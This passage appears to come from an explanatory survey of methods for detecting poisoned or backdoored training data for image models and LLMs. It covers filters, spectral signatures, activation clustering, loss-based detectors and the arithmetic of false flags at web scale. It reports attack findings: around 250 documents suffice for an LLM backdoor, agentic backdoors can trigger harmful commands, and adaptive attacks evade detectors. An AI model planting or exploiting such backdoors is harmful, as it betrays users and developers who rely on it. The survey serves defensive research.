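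Furukawa and Oprea also tried three anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever differs most from it. They applied each one to the questions, to the answers, and to both together. Five of the nine set-ups caught nothing. The best, applied only to the answers, caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another caught 40% of the poison, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, no better than flagging examples at random.

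LLMs may also fail to notice tampering because nobody has asked them to look for it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave three AI agents (systems that carry out a task with little supervision) research questions on topics such as hiring discrimination. The agents could find both genuine datasets and a tampered one online. They analyzed the data rather than training on it, so the experiment tests whether an AI notices tampering, not whether a model would learn from the tampered data.

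The agents flagged the tampered dataset in only 6% of 450 runs, and usually attributed the problem to honest error. Instructing them to research more critically did not reliably improve detection. Some agents believed the attacker's description of the tampered data and questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset. An LLM reviewer should therefore check any description that comes with the data.

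A structured audit worked much better. Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to find papers that used the dataset, check its downloads and ratings, look for statistical anomalies, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. In 150 runs with this audit, the agents flagged the tampered dataset 77% of the time, compared with 8% in a new set of runs without it. In three runs with the audit (2%), they advised against using a genuine dataset.

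Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. Popularity is weaker evidence, because most sites in the experiment counted owners' downloads of their own datasets.

The tampering in these datasets had changed the main trend in each one, for example whether immigration goes with lower birth rates, so an agent could compare that trend with other sources. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large body of web text would hardly change any overall statistic, so these results don't show that an audit would find them.

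### Checking statements against known facts

False medical advice can be fluent, varied and professional in tone, so filters based on wording are unlikely to catch it. A fact-checking filter compares the text with a trusted source, often a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between two things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Software extracts statements from the text, matches the names in them to entries in the graph, and flags a statement if the graph doesn't link those entries in the same way.

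The best-known work on this is *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, by Alber and colleagues (2025). According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre behind the study, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. That rate is far below those in the tests of other filters above. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that models trained on medical misinformation could still do well on common benchmarks, so good scores don't remove the need to check facts.

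Alber and colleagues, however, used a knowledge graph to check a model's output, and success at this doesn't show that the same check would work on training data. A model's answer to a medical question is short and consists mostly of claims. Training documents also describe abandoned theories, quote myths to refute them, and report discoveries that the graph doesn't yet contain. A filter that only looked up each statement would flag many of these passages.

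The two checks also detect different things. If a model gives a false answer, the cause could be poison, an honest mistake in the data, or the model's own tendency to make things up. Checking the answer can stop it from reaching a patient in all three cases, but it doesn't identify a poisoned document to remove. Gyevnár and colleagues add that people build knowledge graphs from published literature, so enough fraudulent papers could corrupt the graph as well.

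### Which poisons content filters catch

Content filters are good at catching poison that is unusual in a way they measure. The clearest cases are meaningless strings, one malicious sentence repeated across many responses, and a sentence structure that few people would use. A fact check could in principle catch plain falsehoods on subjects its database covers well, though the evidence for this comes from model outputs rather than training data.

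In datasets of captioned images, a caption that doesn't fit its image is another possible sign of poisoning, but how well this clue works depends heavily on the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared filters on 19 poisoned datasets of captioned images. CLIPScore filtering, which measures how well the caption matches the image, caught 36.5% of the poison on average. *TraceGuard*'s own filter, which combines several measurements, caught at least 90% in every dataset but wrongly flagged up to 16.2% of the clean examples.

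A poisoned example can still be correct, so checking for correctness may do little to reveal it. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that software owners poison their code to deter companies from training on it without permission. The owners add code that does nothing when the program runs but makes models trained on it worse at programming. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the functions in a large software project, it still passed all 57,764 tests.

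Two filters designed for code caught 41% and 54% of this poison when it made up 10% of a dataset. The poison's share fell only to 7.9% and 8.2%, which implies that the filters also removed roughly 24% and 43% of the clean code. Xiao and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise their poison, and it flagged every clean example as poisoned.

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs some regularity in the poisoned examples, because the model has to learn which cue goes with which behaviour. Filters can look for that regularity, which in a crude attack will be a strange word or a repeated sentence. But a topic, a question format or a type of request can work just as well, and clean data is full of those. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag the clean examples that share them.

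## Using a trained model to pick out the poisoned examples

A filter that inspects raw examples misses triggers that look ordinary. Other detectors first train a model on the suspect data, then examine how the model encodes or learns each example. The model may contain a backdoor, but nobody has to deploy it, and it can expose a trigger that is hard to spot in the data.

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in each of 500 photos of planes and labels them "bird". The photos come from CIFAR-10, a standard training set of 50,000 tiny photos in ten classes. Each photo has 1,024 pixels, and ordinary differences in colour and background are much larger than the one-pixel change. But that pixel is the only reliable clue that these planes should be classed as birds, so the model learns to give it a lot of weight. The model encodes each example internally as a list of numbers, called a representation,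 and the altered planes get representations unlike those of real birds.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, measured the difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added a small pixel pattern to some digits, gave those digits the wrong label, and had software sort the images with each label into two groups. When 10% of the data was poisoned, sorting the raw images put 58.6% of them in the right group, while sorting the trained model's representations of them put 99.97% in the right group.

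### Spectral signatures

The best-known algorithm of this kind comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take one class, such as "bird", and collect the representation $R(x_i)$ of each of its $n$ examples.
3. Calculate the average representation $\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x_i)$ and subtract it from each one.
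4. Find the direction $v$, with length 1, in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$, which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the $1.5\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest number of poisoned examples that the user expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

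Suppose a class has five clean examples, A to E, and one poisoned example, F. Real representations contain many numbers, but these have two to keep the arithmetic simple. The average of the six representations is (3, 3).

| Example | Representation | Minus the average | Distance along $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
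| C | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| D | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| E | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2 |
| F (poisoned) | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 50 |

To find $v$, write it as $(a, b)$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The squared distances of all six examples along this direction add up to $32a^2 + 32b^2 + 60ab$. This sum is largest, at 62, when $a$ and $b$ are both $1/\sqrt{2}$, which is the diagonal from lower left to upper right. The other diagonal gives only 2. When each representation has more numbers, software finds $v$ by a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.

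F's score is more than ten times any other. F also makes the diagonal the direction of greatest variation, since the five clean examples alone vary equally in every direction. The algorithm squares the distances because $v$ could equally point the opposite way, which would make F's distance negative.

If the user expects at most two poisoned examples, the algorithm removes three: F and the clean examples A and B. It would also remove three examples from a class with no poison. On CIFAR-10, a user who allows for 500 poisoned images would lose 750 of the 5,000 images in every clean class, a false-positive rate of 15%.

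Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups:

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ are the average clean and poisoned representations, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction, and $q$ is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. If the condition holds, some cut-off leaves less than a share $q$ of each group on the wrong side. To meet the condition, the averages must be about $7.7\sigma$ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned and about $24.5\sigma$ apart when 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may work at smaller distances, but rarer poison generally has to differ more from the clean examples.

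In their main tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used single pixels and small shapes as triggers and added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. In 14 of 16 runs, filtering left at most ten poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining, presumably because 57 images were too few to teach the model the backdoor. The algorithm also found all the poisoned images in a class that mixed cats with dogs, so it still works when a class has some natural variety.

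The algorithm did much worse on clean-label poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests in which each target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned but correctly labelled. The researchers told the algorithm which class was poisoned and let it flag about 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method beyond photos, to models trained on program code. The attacks on these models succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

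### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering, the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, sorts the examples of each class into two groups instead of scoring them along one direction. It takes each example's representation from the model's last hidden layer, compresses it to ten numbers, and groups the results with the k-means algorithm. This should separate poisoned examples from clean ones because the model arrives at the same label from different features. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, and a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign plus the attacker's sticker.

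K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the user has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested three ways to do this:

- **Size:** In their tests, clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while the poisoned group was usually much smaller than the clean one. This rule needs an upper limit on how much of the class an attacker could have poisoned.
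- **Silhouette score:** This measures how clearly the two groups separate. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- **Retraining:** Software trains a new model without the suspicious group and then has it classify that group. If most of the examples come out as some other class, the group counts as poisoned.

The retraining rule was the most reliable, and it often revealed which class the poisoned examples came from. But it would probably miss most clean-label poison, because a new model's predictions would match the correct labels.

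The method also lists the main words in each group, which a reviewer can check for signs of poisoning. In one test, the researchers added the string "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller group's list contained the string along with "good" and "fun", which are odd main words for a group of negative reviews. A reviewer could then read a few reviews from that group to confirm the problem.

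Activation clustering sorted the film reviews and a set of traffic signs perfectly, but at least 10% of the target class was poisoned in these tests, and later results were much less consistent. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two groups don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested silhouette scores on triggers that work on models nobody has poisoned. Many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that contained the triggers.

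SPECTRE, published in 2021, improves on spectral signatures. If the clean examples in a class already vary a lot in one direction, for instance because some planes are on the ground and others in the sky, the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the poison. SPECTRE makes the poison's signature stronger before it scores the examples. According to *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), it uses clean examples to do this and needs to know the poisoning rate.

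### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean examples have clearly different representations inside the trained model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting backdoor examples is ill-defined without some assumption. But an attacker who knows which assumption a method makes can try to violate it.

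Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two attacks to do this. They tested these and six older attacks on CIFAR-10, normally with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the dataset. The table shows the share of these images that each detector caught, averaged over three runs, and the share of images it removed from an unpoisoned dataset. SCAn is another detector that looks for two separate groups within a class.

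| Detector | Six older attacks | Two adaptive attacks | Removed from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 15% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 1.5% |

SPECTRE was clearly the best against the older attacks, and it removed only 0.2% of the clean images in those tests. Activation clustering caught all the poisoned images in one attack, none in two, and about a third in the other three. These figures are averages of three runs, so where it caught about a third, it may have worked well in one run and failed completely in two.

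Even SPECTRE was nearly useless against the adaptive attacks. After filtering and retraining, one backdoor still worked at least 62% of the time and the other at least 93%. SPECTRE's excellent results on older attacks therefore give no assurance that it would stop an attacker who has read about it.

Evading detection made one of the adaptive attacks less effective. Without any defence, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the older attack it resembles. The attacks also became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used around 1,000 poisoned images. The two groups still differed slightly when the researchers, who knew which images were poisoned, compared them. A better detector might be able to use that difference.

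### How fast the model learns each example

Other detectors track each example's loss during training. The loss, which is the gap between the model's output and the example's label, falls as the model learns. A trigger is often easier to learn than the many features that distinguish a bird from a plane, so the loss on poisoned examples may fall sooner. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training.

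This shortcut does not always exist. Gao and colleagues found that poisoned examples often had higher loss than clean ones when the backdoor worked only on images from one class. Their loss was always higher with Narcissus, an advanced clean-label attack. In such cases, a rule that flags the examples with the lowest loss would mostly select clean data.

Their own detector, Telltale, uses the whole pattern of losses instead. It records the loss of every example after each pass through the dataset, and keeps only the records from after the model stopped improving noticeably. In a CIFAR-10 test with 120 passes, it kept roughly the last 30. A small neural network compresses each example's remaining losses, and a Fourier transform then measures how strongly they fluctuate at different speeds. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups examples with similar patterns.

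DBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, so it can put a clean dataset into one group. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means and set it to find two groups, the detector flagged 51% of a clean dataset. The Fourier transform was just as important. Without it, Telltale caught 83% of the poisoned examples in one test and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones.

The full version did far better:

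| Test | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four common types of trigger, CIFAR-10 | 97.2–99.9% | 0.14–0.23% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Backdoor for one class only, CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Backdoor for one class only, ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Recordings of spoken digits | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| One of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks | 95.3% | 1.97% |
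| CIFAR-10 without poison | none present | 1.24% |

According to the paper's abstract, Telltale caught at least 95.52% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the clean examples in every evaluation. Several rows above fall outside those limits, but they are still strong results, especially since Telltale needs neither trusted clean data nor the poisoning rate. ASSET and CT, two earlier detectors that do need clean data, flagged 37% and 6.6% of the examples in the unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

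In the Narcissus test, 0.05% of the dataset, or about 25 images, was poisoned. Telltale caught about 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean images, so about one flag in 14 was correct. On the clean dataset, it wrongly flagged about 620 images.

Gao and colleagues examined Telltale's errors for two of the triggers. The model had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged, which suggests that many were unusual or mislabelled. At least 60% of the poisoned images that Telltale missed didn't activate the backdoor in the finished model. Given the first result, an investigator could check flagged images for ordinary labelling errors before suspecting an attack.

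The adaptive attack in the table targets detectors that rely on poisoned and clean examples having separate representations, so Telltale's success against it doesn't show how Telltale would fare against an attacker who tries to imitate the loss pattern of clean examples. Telltale also needs many passes through the same data. Developers usually pretrain an LLM on most of its text about once, which leaves no series of losses to analyse, and fine-tuning often takes only a few passes. The tests on text used small classifiers of film reviews and questions.

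### Images with captions

Most of these detectors examine one class at a time, but images from the web come with captions rather than a fixed set of classes. CLIP, a widely used type of model, learns from image-caption pairs by giving matching images and captions similar representations. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for images with unusually distant neighbours. After training CLIP on the suspect data, their software takes a random batch of 1,024 examples and measures how far each representation is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour, for instance the sixteenth. One version then compares this distance with the same measurement for each neighbour:

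$$\text{SLOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest. If an example is 10 units from its sixteenth nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 5 units from its own sixteenth nearest, the example scores 2. A score well above 1 means the example is in a much emptier region than its neighbours.

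This method works better when poisoned images are rare. Poisoned images resemble one another inside the model, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains only 0.1 of them on average, so a poisoned image that does appear has only distant, clean images as neighbours. Spectral signatures, in contrast, need enough poison to influence the direction of greatest variation.

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download. The AUROC was between 0.97 and almost 1 with one type of image encoder (the part of CLIP that produces image representations) and between 0.71 and 0.99 with another. Anti-Backdoor Learning scored between 0.24 and 0.65 across both encoders, probably because CLIP's loss for a pair depends on which other pairs are in the same batch.

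They also used a closely related score to remove the most suspicious 10% of the data, then retrained the model. In nine of the attacks, the backdoor or targeted error had originally succeeded 67% to 100% of the time. After retraining, the success rate fell to below 1% in seven cases, and to 9.6% and 15% in the other two. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

Removing 10% discards about 230,000 pairs, of which at most 2,300 are poisoned, so at least 99% of the removed pairs are clean. This loss was tolerable because CC3M contains many useless images, including placeholders for images that are no longer available.

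*TraceGuard* tested the same detector on 19 poisoned datasets and found that it caught only 7.4% of the poison on average. Even with a simple patch trigger, it caught 4.8% of the poison and removed 5% of the clean examples. That test used 100,000 pairs from CC3M rather than 2.3 million, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a company can't assume that a detector will work as well on the company's data as it did in published tests.

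### A backdoor that nobody seems to have planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison and looked through the highest-ranked images by hand. They noticed many similar pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The dataset contained 798 of these, about 0.03% of the total.

They suspected that the pictures acted as a trigger. To test this, they used an algorithm that searches a trained model for a pattern that makes the model give a chosen answer. The pattern it found for the birthday cake, when added to other photos, worked 92.4% of the time on their own CLIP model. A pattern found the same way from a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M, a related dataset, worked 98.9% of the time.

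Huang and colleagues consider this proof of an unintentional backdoor. The repeated images make that plausible, but the success rates alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the algorithm searches for a pattern that works, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes such patterns in models that nobody attacked. A more direct test would be to train the same model without the 798 images and check whether the algorithm still finds an equally strong pattern.

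If the images are the cause, the detector correctly identified that something in the data had created a backdoor. But there would still be no basis for calling it data poisoning, since nothing suggests that anyone put the cakes there to influence a model. The developer might still want to remove the images, because an attacker could exploit the backdoor however it arose.

### Using a model that someone else has trained

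*TraceGuard*'s filter produces its representations with a public CLIP model, which avoids training on the suspect data. It combines six measurements. In one, it finds the ten images most similar to a given image and checks whether their captions are also similar. It also looks for phrases that recur across captions and tests whether a caption would fit better without a particular phrase. The filter ranks the examples in several ways, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

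Across the 19 poisoned datasets, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. But in one attack, it caught 91% of the poisoned examples and the backdoor's success rate still went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run of the same attack, removing only the poison that the filter had caught left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%. In Tran and colleagues' worst run, by contrast, the backdoor disappeared although almost a quarter of the poison remained. A true-positive rate therefore isn't enough to determine whether a filtered dataset is safe to train on.

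The filter also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of four sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M but 6% of those from part of COCO, another image collection. The filter was reacting to harmless differences between the sources.

Its performance varied with the conditions in other ways too:

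- **Amount of poison:** The filter caught all the poison from an attack called BadCLIP++ in the main comparison. When the researchers built new datasets with varying amounts of it, the filter missed every poisoned example at all four rates below 5%.
- **Choice of public model:** With a different version of CLIP, it caught 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison instead of 100%.
- **Adaptive attackers:** For another attack, an attacker who knew the filter and varied the wording of the text reduced the share caught from 100% to 13%, and the backdoor remained effective. Similar changes to the wording did not help against the filter in two other attacks.

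### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the user must have before starting:

| Method | Trusted clean data | Training on the suspect data | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | No | Yes | Upper limit |
| Activation clustering | No | Yes | Only for the size rule |
| SPECTRE | Yes, according to Gao and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | No | Yes, early stage | User chooses how much to flag |
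| Telltale | No | Yes, with many passes | No |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | No | Yes | User chooses how much to remove |
| *TraceGuard* | No, but a public model | No | No |

Trusted clean data is hard to come by, because a company that could easily verify thousands of examples would have less need for a detector. Users have to guess the poisoning rate. They can set a high upper limit to be safe, but with spectral signatures, raising the limit removes more clean data from every class.

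The first training run usually takes the most computing time. Huang and colleagues' scan of CC3M took 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, but training a CLIP model beforehand took about 100 processor-hours. *TraceGuard* avoids this training run, though its own calculations took three to four hours for its largest dataset, of about 592,000 examples. It also depends on the public model being sound, and the birthday-cake result suggests that at least one such model may not be.

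The model used for detection doesn't have to be the one the company finally deploys. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with the encoder that gave the best detection results and then training any other encoder on what remains. (Scanning a finished model for backdoors is a separate technique, which doesn't require the training data.)

For an LLM, this could mean training a small model on the suspect data to find the poison before paying to train the larger one. If the small model doesn't learn the backdoor, its representations of the poisoned examples may look normal. Tran and colleagues reported that their results held across repeated runs in which the model had learned the backdoor. A small model might never learn a complicated trigger, such as a topic combined with a certain kind of request, even though the larger model would learn it from the same data.

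## What error rates mean in a dataset of real size

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on datasets with between 0.05% and 5% poison. An attack on an LLM can work with a share hundreds of times smaller than 0.05%, and at that level almost all of the detector's flags would be false. With the same detector, the proportion of false flags depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker needs and how many clean ones are in the dataset.

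### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure attacks by the percentage of the training data an attacker controls. Developers train larger models on more text, so poisoning a fixed percentage of the data would take an impractical number of documents for the largest models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

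The harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), over 20 times as many as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of those tokens.

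Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) partly replicates this, with a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

Still, 250 isn't a universal threshold. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

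Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a more ambitious backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a harmful command. They put 2,500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion weights. After all later training, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so chance plays a large part. But with the poisoned share fixed at 0.1%, the attack worked better on larger models, and leading models are far larger than this one.

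Poison also has to get into the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. They estimated that 0.13% of attempts would get through crawling, text extraction and filtering, so getting 250 documents into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts. If the developer also had a model rewrite the text, gibberish would disappear, but about two thirds of false claims would survive.

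In the same study, clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect of poison that favoured one brand over another, and it removed proportionally more from larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size, perhaps because clean fine-tuning data never contains their trigger and so does little to overwrite the backdoor.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). In one experiment, they trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The classifier mistook other digits with the patch for a 7 in only 9.8% of cases. This rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, because those images ruled out the digits' shapes as an explanation for the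 label "7" and left only the patch.

Poison that makes a model worse overall follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with various poisoned shares $\varepsilon$ and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share matters, so an attacker has to add more poison as the dataset grows. Backdoors are therefore the harder case for a detector, because their prevalence can shrink towards zero while they keep working.

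### One poisoned document in a million

Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of the resulting 260 million documents are poisoned, the prevalence is slightly below one in a million. Suppose also that a detector has the error rates reported in the Telltale paper's abstract, with a true-positive rate of 95.52% and a false-positive rate of 0.61%. This is only an illustration, because Telltale needs many passes through the data, which pretraining doesn't provide, and nobody has measured its error rates on web text.

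The detector would flag about 239 of the 250 poisoned documents and 1.59 million clean ones, or some 6,600 false flags for each true one. At one minute per document, reading them all would take a full-time reviewer about 13 years. The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate if the true-positive rate stays the same:

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | False flags per true flag |
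|---|---|---|
| 1.24% (Telltale on unpoisoned CIFAR-10) | 3.2 million | 13,500 |
| 0.61% | 1.59 million | 6,600 |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 109 |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 1.1 |

A flag is as likely to be right as wrong only if the false-positive rate is near one in a million. None of the detectors in the tests described so far came close to that rate on any kind of clean data.

The total number of flags can't be used to tell whether the dataset contains poison either. If each clean document has an independent 0.61% chance of being flagged, the total would typically vary by about 1,300 from one clean dataset to the next. The 239 true flags would be too few to distinguish from that variation.

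Combining detectors would help a lot if their errors were independent. Two detectors with these rates would both flag about 228 poisoned documents and 9,700 clean ones, and requiring a third to agree would reduce those numbers to 218 and 59. But if a harmless page is unusual enough for one detector to flag, the others will probably flag it too. *TraceGuard* required several measurements to agree and still produced false positives on clean data.

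Low precision matters much less if the company deletes everything the detector flags. It would lose 0.61% of its documents, which is little for web data. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, ordinary language and quality filters removed over 90% of the pages with comments. Only 11 poisoned documents would remain, and even 100 were too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

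This filtering only works against an attacker who inserts no more than 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who inserted 5,600, still only 0.002% of the dataset, could expect about 250 to survive the same filter. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall (another name for the true-positive rate).

Deleting a flagged document also doesn't imply that its author did anything wrong. With 6,600 false flags for each true one, a single flag is almost no evidence against the author.

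### A dataset small enough to check

A fine-tuning set is a much easier case. Suppose 1% of 52,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector catches all 520 of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 3,094 examples in total, of which 17% are poisoned. Its false-positive rate is eight times Telltale's, but one person could read every flagged example in less than two weeks.

The 1% assumption is generous, though. If the threshold of about 50 poisoned examples from *The 'Sure' Trap* holds for a dataset of this size, an attacker needs to poison less than 0.1% of it. The same detector's precision would then be about 2%, so 49 out of 50 flags would be wrong. The scan would still be practical, because the reviewer would have only about 2,650 examples to read. In a small dataset, the number of flags is a better guide to whether a scan is practical than precision is.

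### Reading a random sample

A reviewer could also skip the detector and read documents at random. If a share $p$ of the dataset is poisoned, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen documents include at least one poisoned one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Take a sample of 4,000 documents, a quota that also appears in Chinese standards. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the chance that the sample includes one is 0.4%. The sample needed for a 95% chance varies enormously with the dataset:

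| Dataset | Poisoned | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 260 million documents | 250 | 3.1 million |
| 52,000 examples | 50 | about 3,000 |
| 52,000 examples | 520 | about 300 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned example in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the sample has to be about twice as large.

A sample with no poison does limit how much the dataset can contain. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset is poisoned, the chance that a sample of $n$ documents contains no poison is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a limit of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After finding no poison in 4,000 documents, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 0.075%. That rules out crude mass poisoning, but a dataset of 260 million documents could still contain up to 195,000 poisoned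 ones.

### Testing a detector with planted poison

To measure how much poison a detector misses, a company can plant some of its own and count how much of it the detector finds:

1. Make a copy of the data that no production model will train on.
2. Create test poison of each kind that matters to the company, and record where it is.
3. Fix the detector's threshold and all its other settings before anyone sees a result.
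4. Run the detector and count the misses for each kind of poison separately.
5. Run it on verified clean data as well, and count the false flags.

The third step prevents the company from choosing a threshold that happens to suit the test. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which tests whole models instead of single examples, shows how such a choice can mislead. Raising the threshold until the method flagged none of 30 clean models made it look free of false positives, but the same threshold still flagged one model in a set of 48 clean ones. This is unsurprising because, by the rule of three, zero out of 30 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10%. At the strict threshold, the method also correctly identified the poisoned task in only 27 models, compared with up to 72 at lower thresholds.

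How much poison to plant depends on the detector. A perplexity filter scores each document separately, so its error rates don't depend on how common the poison is. The company can plant several hundred poisoned documents, measure the true-positive rate, and calculate the precision for any prevalence it considers realistic. A clustering method compares documents with one another, and its true-positive rate may collapse when poison is rare, as *TraceGuard*'s did for one attack. For such a method, the company should plant a realistic number of poisoned documents and repeat the test on several copies of the dataset.

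A detector that has to train a model first should be tested on poison mixed with clean data from the same task. Clarke and colleagues point out that poison can look harmless in a model trained on the poison alone. Someone who checks a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly clear it.

Finding suitable clean data is just as important. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text, with a threshold that gave 1% false positives on a standard collection of human writing. The researchers checked this rate on real web pages from 2019 to 2021, when there was little AI-written text. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Detecting poison is a different task, but there is no reason to expect laboratory error rates for it to transfer any better. They may be even harder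 to check, since there is no date before which the whole web was free of poison.

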